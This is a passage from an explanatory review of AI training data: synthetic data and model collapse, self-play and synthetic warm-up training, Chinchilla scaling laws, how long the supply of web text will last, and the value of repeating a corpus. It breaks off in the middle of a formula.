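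When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on the original kind of story rose with each generation. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones instead, the loss stayed level or fell. Models trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger quantity of data does not explain the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so the original data in this experiment was also model output.

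Linear regression, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, makes the reason clear. Let ε be the squared error that noise causes when a model is fitted to one batch of data. If each generation replaces the data, every new fit adds another ε. If data accumulates, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the fit by only 1/i as much and adds at most ε/i² to the squared error:

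Replacing: ε(1 + 1 + 1 + …) = nε after n generations

Accumulating: ε(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65ε

After 100 generations, the error is 100ε in the first case and at most 1.64ε in the second. If the i-th generation instead trains on i batches that all come from the latest model, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum is about 5.2 after 100 generations and keeps growing slowly.

This bound keeps the error from growing without limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the error will shrink. The first model's error was ε, and someone who accumulated synthetic data forever could end up with an error about 65% larger.

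Accumulation worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a type of image generator on 200,000 photographs of faces. Its error continued to rise even when they kept all the data, though much more slowly than when they replaced old data. The generated faces still varied in major ways, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared.

Later theoretical work adds conditions. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), Barzilai and Shamir showed in 2025 that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain technical assumptions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on keeping a high enough proportion of real data. That may not be enough, since *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Context Collapse*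 (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "collapse" to mean two things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that keeps growing over generations. In the proof about 0.1%, it means error that stops falling as the dataset grows.

A simple average illustrates the second meaning. Suppose measurements of some quantity vary by about 10 units, and 0.1% of them come from a faulty instrument that reads 10 units too high. The faulty readings raise the average by about 0.01 units, however many measurements we collect. With 1,000 measurements, the random error is about 0.3 units, which hides the fault. With a billion, the random error is about 0.0003 units, so nearly all the error comes from the faulty instrument. A small amount of poor synthetic data may therefore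 matter most to developers who have the most data.

Real data also doesn't remove errors that the training procedure introduces. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that receive some fresh real data at every generation. It derives a lower bound on the error from a single generation and tracks how these errors accumulate.

But repeated copying does not always end in collapse. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) finds that generations of simple networks can settle on a stable, structured dataset. These networks lack the nonlinear steps that language models rely on, but the result suggests that regular patterns may survive copying better than isolated details.

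### Filtering with a verifier

Another remedy is to check the output before training on it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting good synthetic examples can prevent collapse, and analyses when this works.

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is right, and a verifier passes right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The share of right answers among those that pass is

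pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, and the verifier passes 90% of right answers (a = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1). Then 93% of the answers that pass are right. A model that learned to reproduce this mixture would start the next round with 93% of its answers right. The verifier helps despite its mistakes because it passes right answers more often than wrong ones. If a and b were equal, the share of right answers would stay at 60%.

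A verifier can filter out errors and still let a model's outputs become less varied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites work showing that biased selection can speed up collapse. For example, a filter that mostly passes proofs in a familiar style would gradually eliminate other styles, even if every proof it passed was valid. The training run that Yue and colleagues followed may have had a mild form of this problem, since pass@256 fell while pass@1 rose.

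### When a model checks its own answers

Many tasks have no proof checker or test suite, so researchers have tried using the model itself as the verifier. This can work only if the model is better at recognizing right answers than at producing them, a difference called the generation–verification gap. People often have such a gap, as when someone can't recall a name but recognizes it in a list.

A gap that exists at the start tends to close as the model trains. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% contain careless slips and 10% come from a misconception. When checking its work, the model passes all the right answers and catches nine slips out of ten. It misses every misconception, because it holds the same mistaken belief when checking as when answering. If each round of training reproduces the mixture of answers that passed the previous check, the shares change as follows:

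| Round | Right | Slips | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 82.2% | 4.1% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 0.4% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 0.04% | 14.3% |

Almost all the improvement comes in the first round, and after the third the model can't detect any remaining errors. Misconceptions have also become more common, replacing some of the slips.

Real models seem to follow a similar course. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which the benefits of having a model revise its own text usually level off within a few rounds. Models often fail to correct an error even when someone tells them where it is, and mistaken self-criticism can strengthen a wrong belief. To fix this, the model needs a check that doesn't share its blind spots, such as running a program to see what it does, rather than more rounds of revision.

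### Systems that set their own problems

RLVR automates the checking, but people usually still supply the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both invents the problems and solves them. All the problems are about short programs, so running the code gives the right answer.

Notes titled *Absolute Zero Reasoner* describe three kinds of task. For a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, the model may have to predict the output for the list 3, 1, 3, find an input that produces 1, 3, or write the program given only some of its inputs and outputs.

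Choosing useful problems is harder than checking the answers, because the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. *Absolute Zero* therefore trains the model to propose the tasks it will learn the most from. The method uses "zero data" only in the sense that nobody supplies problems or solutions, since it starts with a language model that has already learned from human text.

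R-Zero, another system from 2025, also generates its own questions, but they are mathematics questions in ordinary language, so it can't check the answers simply by running code. Instead, it has the solver answer each question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. That works while the solver is usually right. As the questions get harder, the most common answer is more often wrong, and training then reinforces the mistake. The improvement should stop around the point where the most common answer becomes unreliable.

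A system can level off even with a perfect checker if it stops finding problems it can learn from. For example, it could generate a million correct variations on a method it already knows. In a position paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems keep improving only if each round supplies new information that the model can learn.

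One way to keep problems varied is to build them from material that people made. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026), a model inserts increasingly complex bugs into real software projects and learns to repair them. People don't have to describe the bugs or write test commands, but the method still depends on their code, which contains far more variety than the model would be likely to invent from nothing.

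### Pretraining without human data

Cowsik and colleagues went further than these systems by starting with random parameters for both the generator, which writes small programs, and the learner, which predicts the programs' output.

The programs run on a simple imaginary computer with a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The basic instructions move along the row, add or subtract one, repeat a group of instructions, and read or write a byte. Ten more instructions are shortcuts for common combinations. Any sequence of instructions runs without an error, so even a random generator produces valid programs. For example, one program adds one to a cell, then repeatedly writes out the cell's value and adds two, which produces 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Given enough memory and time, programs in this language can compute anything a computer can, so in principle the generator can produce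 any kind of pattern.

The difficulty is finding useful programs among the vast number of possible ones. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can earn that reward simply by writing random bytes. They settled on a measure of learning progress:

r = |⟨∇L(y; θ), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ)⟩|

Here y is the program's output, θ is the list of the learner's current parameters, and θ_past is the list of its parameters from halfway through the training so far. The gradient ∇L(y; θ) shows how changing each parameter would affect the loss on this output, and P scales the parameters as the training algorithm does. The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

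The reward is high if learning this output would change the parameters in the same direction as the learner's recent progress. A page of repeated As gets almost no reward once the learner has mastered it, because the gradient is close to zero. Random bytes get little reward because their gradient points in no consistent direction, so the products mostly cancel.

Each round includes new programs, edited versions of earlier successes, and old programs that the learner sees again. The learner then trains on all their outputs, and reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write programs with high rewards. By round 512, the generator had found programs that produce Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers ran 164 million randomly chosen programs and found none of these sequences, only simple arithmetic ones.

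As a baseline, they trained learners only on randomly chosen programs, and these improved much more slowly with additional computation. The following losses are in bits per byte, for groups of four models with one million parameters each. Guessing blindly among all 256 possible bytes would give a loss of 8.

| Source of training data | Web text | Photographs | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.29 |
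| Self-play with rewards shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 2.50 |
| Randomly chosen programs | 7.75 | 7.83 | 3.02 |

The reward clearly matters, but most of the improvement on text may come from other parts of the procedure, such as replaying and editing earlier programs. When the researchers shuffled the rewards so that they no longer matched the programs that earned them, the loss on text still fell from 7.75 to 5.96. Correctly matched rewards lowered it by another 0.62.

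### Predictable improvement, but a high loss

The learners' loss followed a power law in the amount of computation, C:

L(C) = E + A C^(−α)

E is the level the loss approaches, A is a constant, and α determines how fast the loss gets there. The table compares the fitted values of α with published ones from models trained directly on each kind of data.

| Data | α from self-play | α from training on such data |
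|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Photographs | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

With α = 0.123, ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the loss above E. The values of α for text and photographs are similar to or higher than those for ordinary training, but they aren't very precise. When the researchers stored the same photographs with the bytes in a different order, α was 0.066 instead of 0.145.

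The DNA result also needs some care because its data uses only eight different symbols, so a model that learns only this already has a loss of 3 bits. The web text and DNA results are also not fully independent of natural data, because the researchers used both kinds of data to choose settings such as the learning rate.

A similar α doesn't mean a similar loss, because E can be much higher. At 5.34 bits per byte, the small models predict text about as well as guessing among 40 equally likely characters. A predictor that uses only how often each character occurs in English does better, at roughly 4.5 bits. One model in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.978 bits per byte, which is like guessing between two equally likely characters, with 99% of its training computation used on ordinary web text. The comparison is rough because that model was far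 larger and the text came from a different collection. The larger self-play models also did better than the small ones, but all had fewer than 25 million parameters.

### Synthetic data as a warm-up

A model trained only on synthetic data predicts text badly, but it might learn from text faster than a model with random parameters. Researchers call this first stage of training pre-pretraining. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), a forerunner of the self-play work, the synthetic data came from random computations, with no generator designed to make them useful.

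Cowsik and colleagues tested the idea on their largest model. After self-play, it needed 320 million tokens of audio before it stopped improving, compared with 496 million for a model that started from random parameters. For photographs, the numbers were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in loss between the two models was much smaller at the end than at the start, and the comparison leaves out the computation spent on self-play.

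In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict neural cellular automata before it saw any text. Each automaton is a grid of coloured cells that changes step by step according to a rule set by a randomly generated neural network. The researchers left out automata whose behaviour was too easy to compress. Stern and colleagues report that 164 million tokens of this data improved the perplexity of a 1.6-billion-parameter model by 5.7%.

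Lee and colleagues designed their data by hand, whereas *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to search for better data. Claude writes a program that generates sequences of symbols, and the researchers test it by training a very small network on those sequences and then on real text or puzzles. They keep the program if the network does better than before. Claude then rewrites it, and the cycle repeats for ten rounds. The researchers keep training the same network throughout the search, which takes less compute than training a new one for every program.

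With the resulting programs, new networks needed 9–33% fewer steps of training on real data to reach the same perplexity as with hand-designed data. The programs' advantage over the other kinds of synthetic data shrank as that training continued, from 0.78–1.55 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps to 0.06–0.14 after 20,000.

In another test, Gu and colleagues hid the task from Claude, which was to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks (Blocksworld). Claude saw only its own programs and their scores, and it added no rules about planning. Networks trained on the resulting data solved 19.6% of the problems, compared with 21.6% when Claude could see the task. Both results varied widely between runs, so this is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. But networks that weren't trained on synthetic data solved none, so the general patterns in the data evidently helped.

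### What the warm-up costs

Training on synthetic data uses computation that could have gone into training on text. Stern and colleagues tested whether it is worth that computation, using neural cellular automata, nested brackets, computer code and an artificial language of definitions and references.

They first reproduced one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then changed the scale of the random starting values in the model's embeddings, which represent each token. This improved the model without synthetic training by 9.0%, and the advantage of the automata disappeared. Synthetic training had apparently compensated for a poor choice of starting values.

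When synthetic training was added without reducing the training on text, it still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with good starting values. By one billion tokens, the benefit was gone.

When total computation was equal, training partly on synthetic data never gave a lower loss on text than training on ordinary text alone. With only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating that text worked better than spending any of the computation on synthetic data. Synthetic data did no better at the largest scale tested, an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. At the smallest computation budget, some models trained with synthetic data scored higher on a set of general benchmarks, but models that spent the same share of computation on additional ordinary text improved about as much.

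Forgetting may be part of the reason. Once training on text began, the models quickly got worse at predicting the synthetic data. Mixing a little synthetic data into every batch prevented this but didn't significantly improve their predictions of text.

Stern and colleagues did not test data from self-play or from PRECOCIAL, so those methods might do better, but neither has passed the same test. Cowsik and colleagues, like Gu and colleagues, gave their comparison models no extra computation in place of the synthetic training. Both groups also used small models with little real data, the conditions in which Stern and colleagues also found a benefit. For now, there is reasonable evidence that synthetic warm-ups help when text is scarce and computation is plentiful, but no good evidence that they help otherwise.

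### Structure can be generated, but facts cannot

Cowsik and colleagues use the term "universal structure" for the general regularities that self-play can teach, and "contingent information" for whatever is specific to our world. They propose that the loss depends on both:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D_c is the amount of contingent information, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. As long as computation is available, self-play can reduce the last term by increasing D_u. It adds nothing to D_c, so the third term stays high however long training continues.

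The formula is a hypothesis that fits the power laws, and the researchers haven't measured D_c and D_u separately. They cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. The experiments by Stern and colleagues suggest otherwise for language models of ordinary size. If a shortage of universal structure were holding those models back, adding more should have helped beyond one billion tokens of text. A likely explanation is that text contains plenty of copying, nesting and counting, so a model soon learns these without special preparation.

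Contingent information also includes much more than names and dates. Nothing in mathematics determines that "Wednesday" has a silent d, or that English speakers say "heavy rain" but "strong wind". A model must learn a language's whole vocabulary from people who use it, which helps explain why learners trained on billions of bytes of program output still predicted English so badly. Synthetic data can help a model learn contingent information only if it is made from human text, for example by rewriting an existing corpus so that a model learns more from the facts already in it.

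## How much of AI progress came from more data, and is the supply running out?

Language models still depend on text that people wrote, and since about 2000 researchers have improved their systems partly by collecting more of it. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the data, because models and computing budgets grew at the same time.

### The argument for volume

In 2001, most researchers in language processing compared their algorithms on a million words or less. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) used up to a billion. The task was to choose between words people often confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Nobody had to label the examples, because published text nearly always contains the right word. Banko and Brill compared four learning algorithms, one of which looked only at the words immediately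 before and after the one to be chosen. Accuracy kept rising as they added text, so a weak algorithm with a large corpus could beat a better one with a small corpus.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira generalized from results like this, arguing that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. One of their examples was a program that fills a hole in a photograph with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and well with millions.

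They also explained why translation and speech recognition had advanced faster than some easier tasks. People translate documents and caption broadcasts every day for reasons unrelated to machine learning, so large collections of examples already existed. Tasks that needed experts to label examples had no such collections.

Image recognition was slower to follow this advice. By 2017 its models and computers had grown a great deal, but its largest standard training set still had about a million pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained on 300 million, even though about 20% of the labels were wrong. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. On ImageNet, the standard test, a model first trained on the 300 million pictures scored 79.2%,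 compared with 77.5% for one that was not. Larger models gained more from the extra pictures than smaller ones did.

### The Chinchilla law

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters and the amounts of data and computation. It advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on a larger model. With ten times the computation, the model should be 5.5 times as large but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Most developers did roughly this. Over the next two years, the largest models grew from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, while their training data stayed near 300 billion tokens.

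Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice by training more than 400 models. They found instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computation calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Kaplan and colleagues got a different result partly because they had used the same training schedule for every run, whatever its length. A schedule sets how quickly the training algorithm makes its adjustments smaller, and one that is too long for a run leaves the final loss higher than necessary. This made training on less data look worse than it was, which distorted their estimate of how model size and data should grow.

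To check their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more than four times as many tokens. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The comparison is unusually clean evidence for the value of data, because the computation was nearly equal and the training methods differed only slightly.

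The researchers summarized their experiments in a formula now known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

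For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the model term is 0.052 and the data term is 0.251, which gives a loss of about 1.99. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are 0.083 and 0.163, and the loss is about 1.94. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers its loss by 0.031, but its smaller dataset raises it by 0.088.

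These constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the position and colour of dots in a published figure. Fitting the same formula to these points gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. One of the original researchers confirmed that the team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which caused the fitting program to stop too early.

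The correction removed an inconsistency. The original constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, based on their other two estimation methods, and the corrected constants also give about 20. A later refit in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) also found that model size and data should grow together, and that the original team had greatly overstated the precision of its estimate.

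### How much data a larger model can replace

A developer who runs short of text but can afford a model of any size can also use the Chinchilla law to estimate how much text the extra parameters can replace.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. The extra parameters lower the model term by α percent, and the missing data raises the data term by β percent. The best split is where these two changes cancel out:

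α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At this point the model term is β/α times as large as the data term. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit, so that the model term disappears. The loss stays the same if the data term grows to fill the gap, which happens when the dataset shrinks from D to D′:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

Solving for the ratio gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

An infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 8.5 with the original constants, or about 7.1 with the corrected ones, so it would still need at least roughly an eighth of the data. The same method gives the saving for finite increases in model size.

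| Size of the model, compared with the compute-optimal one | Reduction in data, original constants | Reduction in data, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 100 times | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Unlimited | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

A model ten times as large that trains on 3.7 times less data takes 2.7 times as much computation, a fairly modest increase. A model 100 times as large takes about 17 times as much, and by then most of the possible saving in data has been made.

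Dwarkesh Patel reports the same calculation in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), with a factor of about ten. He uses it to argue that size alone cannot explain why people learn from so much less data. His argument hardly depends on the exact constants. Moving either corrected exponent by one standard error leaves the factor between 6.6 and 7.8. If the two exponents were equal, they would have to be about 0.1 for the factor to reach 1,000.

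The form of the equation matters more, because it adds the two terms together, so no number of parameters can reduce the data term. The equation also describes ordinary training, in which a model sees most of its text only once. The largest models in the fit had 16 billion parameters, so applying it to an infinite model is a large extrapolation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) shows that better training recipes can get considerably more out of a fixed corpus, which changes the curve itself.

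### How much of the improvement came from data

Developers took the advice to use more text. The following counts are for models whose developers disclosed them.

| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion |
| Gopher | 2021 | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| DBRX | 2024 | 12 trillion |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion |

From GPT-3 to Llama 3, the number of training tokens grew fifty-fold in about four years, or roughly 2.7 times a year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised) found a similar rate of 2.4 times a year across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024.

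Little public information exists on how much data the most capable models were trained on. OpenAI did not report the size of GPT-4's dataset, and Google did not report Gemini Ultra's. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from the computation used that models of that scale were trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Patel estimates that current frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. That range is too wide to show whether the earlier growth has continued.

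The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how much the extra data contributed. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the law's model-size term stays β/α times as large as its data term, so the two shrink in proportion. With the corrected constants, this ratio is 1.05, so more data accounts for just under half of the fall in loss and larger models for the rest. With the original constants, data's share is about 55%.

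This estimate covers only the improvement from scaling up pretraining, not from better methods or better data. It measures loss, not the ability to do useful work. Developers also did not always follow the path it describes, and the models between GPT-3 and Chinchilla grew with almost no extra data. Adding data also has diminishing returns. With the corrected constants, halving the data term takes nearly seven times as much text.

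### How much text is left

To estimate the supply, Villalobos and colleagues started with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is repetitive or badly written. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse. They also estimate that training on the good text several times increases the effective supply up to five-fold. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

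If the largest datasets had 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and grew by a factor of 2.4 each year, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The researchers' fuller model, which also accounts for limits on computing, gives a median year of 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

The limit could come sooner because developers often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends. This wastes computation during training, but the resulting model needs less to run. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used nearly 100 times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. If developers trained frontier models at five times the recommended ratio, they would exhaust the supply about a year earlier.

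New sources of text wouldn't delay the shortage by much. When demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, even a sixfold increase in supply lasts only two more years. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also violate the privacy of the people who wrote it.

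Paying people to write would be slow and very expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce about 70 trillion words in a year, roughly the scale of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most open datasets come from. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to Kim and colleagues, while the computation that developers use for pretraining grows four-fold. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI, now puts the rate for frontier language models at five-fold a year, with a 90% interval of four-fold to six-fold. At five-fold, computation would grow 3,125-fold in five years. A developer following the Chinchilla law would then want 56 times as much text, but the web would have grown by only about 16%.

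### Peak data

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. He expected pretraining in its current form to end, and mentioned agents, synthetic data and using more computation when a model answers as possible successors.

Whether he was right about the supply depends on which text you count. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are only 3% of the estimate for the indexed web, but most developers cannot copy Google's index. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens, and if 10–40% of those are usable, the supply is 13 to 52 trillion. Llama 3 may therefore have already used a large part of the usable text that was easy to get.

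Progress did not slow down afterwards. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI gives a rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. "Peak data" did not cause AI to stall. In 2023, Dario Amodei had put the chance of such a stall at 10%.

Sutskever's narrower claim has held up better, since much of the later gain came from reinforcement learning instead of a larger web crawl. A shortage of human text can limit pretraining while developers make rapid progress with reinforcement learning.

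### Does better data explain recent progress?

Patel argues that data is still "the real driver of progress". He says it isn't clear that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data in the last few years, and that developers have mainly given them more, better and more varied examples. He counts reinforcement learning as part of this because it produces its own training examples.

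Defining data this broadly makes the claim hard to refute. By that definition, AlphaGo Zero improved because of its 4.9 million games, even though producing those games required its search algorithm. The claim is more informative when limited to text and examples that people made, or to which tasks developers chose to train on.

Patel's main evidence is that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, a figure from Epoch AI. He reasons that competitors can copy a model's behaviour by training on its answers, but they can't see its training settings or the details of its design. If hidden techniques were behind most of the progress, catching up should be harder.

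Some evidence supports the first step. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that smaller companies can multiply their computation several times over by training on larger models' output, and that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing so without permission. But this doesn't establish what made the original model good. Suppose a company invents a better training algorithm and its model improves. A competitor that distils the model gets much of the improvement without learning about the algorithm. The competitor's gain came from data, even though the original improvement came from a method. Companies can also catch up by using published methods such as GRPO.

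Estimates of algorithmic progress seem to suggest the opposite. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with a wide 95% range of about 1.3 to 6.3. At that rate, developers would need about one-fortieth as much computation after four years. If the computation they use grows five-fold a year, better methods account for a little over a third of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

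But neither number measures the contribution of data separately. Processing more tokens takes more computation, so the growth in computation already includes the use of larger datasets. The "algorithmic" gain includes better datasets. For example, if a developer removes junk from a corpus and the model then reaches the same loss with 2.5 times less training, that counts as a year of algorithmic progress, although the learning algorithm hasn't changed. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what fraction of the measured gain comes from doing more with less data.

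The distinction between progress from algorithms and progress from data can be arbitrary. Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same computation, so by the usual accounting its advantage was algorithmic, even though the main change was training on more data.

Methods and data also affect each other's value. Suppose a model with old methods and old data scores 50 on some test. New data alone raises the score to 60, new methods alone also raise it to 60, and the two together raise it to 80. The new data adds 10 points if it comes before the new methods and 20 if it comes after, and neither answer is more correct. Comparing them would require at least training all four versions with equal computation. Outsiders can't do this for frontier models because companies don't release the datasets or fully describe the methods.

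On this evidence, Patel is probably right that the range of tasks in the training data explains a lot about what recent models can do. His stronger claim, that data rather than better methods drove most of the progress, remains unproven.

### Buying examples from experts

AI companies' spending gives some indication of what they think they lack. According to Transformer, their spending on outside data has risen over two years to billions of dollars a year. They spend tens of billions on computing, but some of that goes into generating data. One guess is that this takes about 20% of their computation, which would add billions more to data spending at each company.

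Much of the money pays for specific work. According to Patel, Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data, advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings or prepare market research. These experts write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Other specialists build training environments, which are simulated workplaces or applications where a model practises and is scored. Patel estimates that each skill takes hundreds of experts.

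There is very little of this material compared with pretraining data. If experts cost $100 an hour and write 1,000 words an hour, a billion dollars buys ten billion words, less than 0.1% of the text that Llama 3 trained on. Companies would be unlikely to pay that much unless each example were worth far more than an average web page. An expert's marking scheme can also be reused, since a model may attempt one task hundreds of times.

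Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to use existing data instead of hoping for labelled examples that don't exist. The largest companies can now afford to have those examples made, but expertise is harder to scale up than web crawling. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the supply of top specialists is limited. One of his projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and it needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems. He also warns that building environments too fast produces "slop".

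Researchers disagree about whether money can overcome this shortage. Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought expects that automated AI research will find more efficient ways to learn, after which a model would need only a little human data in each new field. Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist in any form. Engineers at a chip factory, for example, know many things they have never written down. Even if they all wore cameras and explained each step aloud, Reed thinks that gathering enough data to begin would take months and that the first attempt to train on it would fail.

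## How much more can be learned from a fixed corpus?

When developers can't get more text, they can train on the same text again. Each complete pass over a corpus is an epoch. Until 2023, developers trained most large language models for only one epoch, and some researchers advised against more.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much models gain from repeated data. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 178 billion tokens once, and another of the same size was trained on 44 billion tokens four times. Both runs used the same amount of computation, and the second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

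Later passes help less. The researchers summarized their results in a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens in the corpus, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The table gives D′ as a multiple of the corpus size.

| Passes over the corpus | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
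|---|---|
| 1 | 1 corpus |
| 4 | 3.7 corpora |
| 16 | 10.5 corpora |
| 40 | 14.9 corpora |
| No limit | 16 corpora |

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the practical advice from this work: models can train on the same data for four passes with almost no loss of quality, and useful gains continue to about 16 passes and end at about 40.

Newer measurements put the value of repeated text lower. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. But when total training was 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, the repeated text was worth on average only half as much as fresh text by the fourth or fifth pass. Five passes over a corpus would then be worth about as much as fresh text three times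 its size, while the older formula gives 4.5 times. At 300 tokens per parameter, the average value took about ten passes to fall by half, so the useful number of passes differs between models.

The order of the repeats matters too. Going through the whole corpus and then starting again works much better than reading one portion several times before moving on to the next.

### Overfitting

In practice, extra passes over the same text eventually cause overfitting, where the loss on new text rises even though the loss on the training text continues to fall. The formula for D′ doesn't account for this, since it implies that extra passes may become useless but never do harm.

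Suppose one web page in the corpus gives a plumber's telephone number. On the first pass, a model may learn that a number usually follows the words "call us on". After twenty passes, it can reduce its training loss further by memorizing the digits, which will not help it predict any other page. Larger models can memorize more of these details, so they overfit sooner.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for this to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, the penalty is

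P R N/U

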